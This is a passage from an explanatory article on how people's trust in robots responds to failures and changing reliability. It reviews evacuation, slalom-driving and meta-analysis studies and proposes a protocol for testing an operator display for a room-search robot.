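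Participants' reported trust also correlated strongly with whether they used the robot (0.745). If half had used the robot and half had reported trusting it, the two would have matched for about 87% of participants. But participants reported their trust after choosing whether to use the robot, so some may have adjusted their answers to fit their choice.

The maze experiments left out the failures that were hardest to notice. In a pilot, the researchers tried robots that went round in loops, searched everywhere except the exit or kept driving into a wall. Participants often did not realise the robot had failed, and some followed it for more than 15 minutes. The researchers dropped these failures because the sessions took too long or the failure was unclear. That made sense for a study of how people react to failure, but an operator's test should include errors that are hard to notice, because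 those are what a display needs to reveal.

Results varied widely in later virtual evacuations. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes experiments in which a robot either led people all the way to an exit or directed them to the next robot along the route. Some participants also saw a crowd running the other way.

| What participants had seen | Followed a robot that led them | Followed robots that directed them |
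|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, crowd running the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake and crowd | Under 12% | 3% |

Wagner says that physical experiments meant to confirm the group's simulation studies have had mixed results. In the only physical evacuation test by another group that he knew of, about 12% of people followed the robot. The finding that everyone follows a faulty robot therefore does not generalise. People's behaviour depends heavily on how the robot guides them and what else they can see. The crowd's effect suggests that independent evidence can reduce over-reliance, but a remote operator often has little such evidence.

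The objection about staged danger is weaker for studies of operators than for studies of evacuees, who have to believe the fire is real. Operators sit at a screen in a safe place even during a real mission. Simulations can reproduce much of that work, but not the knowledge that a mistake may kill somebody.

### When reliability changes during a run

Smoke can make a reliable robot unreliable halfway through a mission, so testers need to know how quickly users' trust adjusts. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) had people guide a real robot through a slalom course while doing a second task. Participants could let the robot drive itself or share control with it. Its self-driving became less reliable early, midway or late in a run, and these drops affected both participants' trust and their use of self-driving. Their trust was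 more strongly related to their own actions than to the robot's performance.

In *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*, Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues later analysed how participants switched between the two modes. After each wrong turn, a spoken warning gave the number of errors so far and the penalty.

| When reliability dropped | Switches between modes | Switches prompted by a warning |
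|---|---|---|
| Early | 125 | 11 |
| Midway | 181 | 17 |
| Late | 94 | 11 |

Participants switched most often when the drop came midway. About 90% of all switches were not responses to a warning, so counting only responses to warnings would miss most of them.

Among participants who did switch after a warning, those who had received more warnings reported lower trust (a correlation of −0.40) but spent more time in full self-driving mode (0.42). Judging by a questionnaire alone, they would have seemed to rely on the robot less. Kaniarasu and colleagues hypothesize that people could not tell the robot's failures from their own and settled for the easier way of driving. The correlations come from few cases.

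The evidence on reaction speed is inconsistent. By one measure, participants took about twice as long to abandon self-driving after a midway drop in reliability as after an early one. But when measured by the time between the latest warning and the switch, they were slowest after an early drop. Testers should therefore decide in advance which delay to measure, starting from the moment reliability changes.

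Asking about trust only at the end of a run can miss changes during it. Suppose an operator's trust starts at 6 out of 7, falls to 3 after several early errors and climbs back to 6. A final questionnaire would record only the last 6. Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, found that questionnaires after a run hide trust lost to early drops in reliability. They also found that trust has inertia, so it lags behind changes in reliability. Showing the robot's confidence changed how people divided control, independently of their trust.

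*Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024) describes one way to track changes in trust. Participants commanded a robot arm on a simulated space station and could move a trust slider beside the video whenever they liked. The slider takes little time to use, but a busy operator may forget it when trust is changing. Testers can get more regular data by pausing a simulation at set times to ask a single question, but this interrupts the work.

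People may also react too soon. In the virtual-reality experiment in *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024), participants judged the robot's reliability before they had enough evidence. Even an observer who learns whether each report was correct needs a fair number of reports. Suppose this observer concludes that reliability has fallen when at least two of five reports are wrong. The observer would detect a drop from 90% to 60% in 66% of cases, and would wrongly conclude there was a drop in 8% of cases if reliability stayed at 90%. With 20 reports and a threshold of at least five errors, the figures are 95% and 4%. Researchers who lower reliability for only five reports would therefore blame users for missing a drop that even this observer would miss about a third of the time.

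### The 2011 meta-analysis

A meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues, which combines the results of separate studies, started from 29 studies of trust in robots published between 1996 and 2010. Ten had usable correlations, and 11 had usable comparisons between experimental groups. The results for the group comparisons use Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If trust ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, a d of 0.71 is a difference of 0.71 points.

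| Factor | Average correlation with trust | Average d in experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's performance | 0.34 (5 studies) | 0.71 (2 studies) |
| Robot's other attributes, such as its personality or closeness | 0.03 (5 studies) | 0.47 (8 studies) |
| Environment, including team and task | 0.11 (4 studies) | 0.47 (5 studies) |
| Person | 0.09 (7 studies) | −0.02 (2 studies) |

The results behind these averages vary widely. Sampling error explains only about 3% of the variation among the five correlations for performance. The published variance, 0.43, is so large that at least one of the five must have been negative, unless the figure is a mistake. The two experiments on personal factors also gave very different values, 0.01 and −0.88, so the average near zero does not mean that experience or personality makes no difference.

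Even a strong correlation between performance and trust would not mean that people's trust was calibrated. If a robot's reliability fell by 40 points and everyone's trust fell by 5, the correlation could be perfect while people trusted the robot far too much. Hancock and colleagues also note that nearly all the studies asked people about their trust once, after a single session, and that there was little evidence on false alarms. Their analysis is still influential, and *Human–Robot Interaction in Indoor Mobile Robotics*, a 2026 review, takes its framework for trust from it. But Hancock and colleagues' data predate the newer experiments, and designers cannot use the analysis to determine how much trust should change when smoke appears.

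### A protocol for testing a display

For the invented room-search robot, testers could compare an old display with a new one as follows:

1. Recruit the people who will use the robot, such as trained operators and incident commanders. Give every group the same briefing about the robot's errors, because Lewis and colleagues report that faults do not necessarily reduce trust when people know about them beforehand.

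2. Build simulated searches from recorded sensor data, so that testers know who is in each room. Add radio traffic and a deadline, and let reports arrive at the rate expected on site. Tell users the outcome of a report only when they would learn it during a real mission.

3. Include the robot's errors at their real rate. If 1.4% of "no person" reports are wrong, 200 such reports contain about three errors, too few to measure how many users accept. Collecting 40 would take almost 2,900 reports. Testers can therefore run extra sessions with more errors, but should report them separately, because users who often see the robot fail will probably trust it less. Some errors should come in succession, as they would in smoke. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, point out that robots can fail repeatedly in one interaction, while much research has looked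 at single failures.

4. Change the reliability midway without announcing it, for instance by thickening the smoke. The display should show whatever its monitor would really detect. For half the users, start in smoke and let it clear, to find out whether they begin to rely on the robot again. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues likewise studied both rising and falling reliability, over 300 trials. Each phase should be long enough for an attentive user to notice the change.

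5. Measure the robot alone by accepting every report, and the person alone by showing the raw images without the robot's verdict. If the person alone makes 165 correct decisions out of 200, the old display's 160 is worse than having no verdict at all. The new display's 172 beats both the person and the robot.

6. Record every acceptance and rejection, how long it took and what the user expected of the next 20 reports. Ask about self-confidence too. In one study that Lewis and colleagues cite, the difference between people's trust in the automation and their confidence in themselves was the only predictor of whether they relied on it. An operator who accepts a wrong report may need practice in reading thermal images more than a new display.

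7. Repeat the test after several weeks of regular use, with the same people and new searches. Novelty wears off, and a long run without visible errors may make users careless. If they accepted 30% of wrong reports at first and accept 50% later, while the robot's error rate has stayed the same, the display's early benefit is fading. If an update has changed the error rate, testers need to measure the robot alone again before they can interpret the users' results.

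Before the first session, testers should also decide what result would justify adopting the display. For this robot, they could set limits on the number of occupied rooms left unsearched and the number of needless entries.
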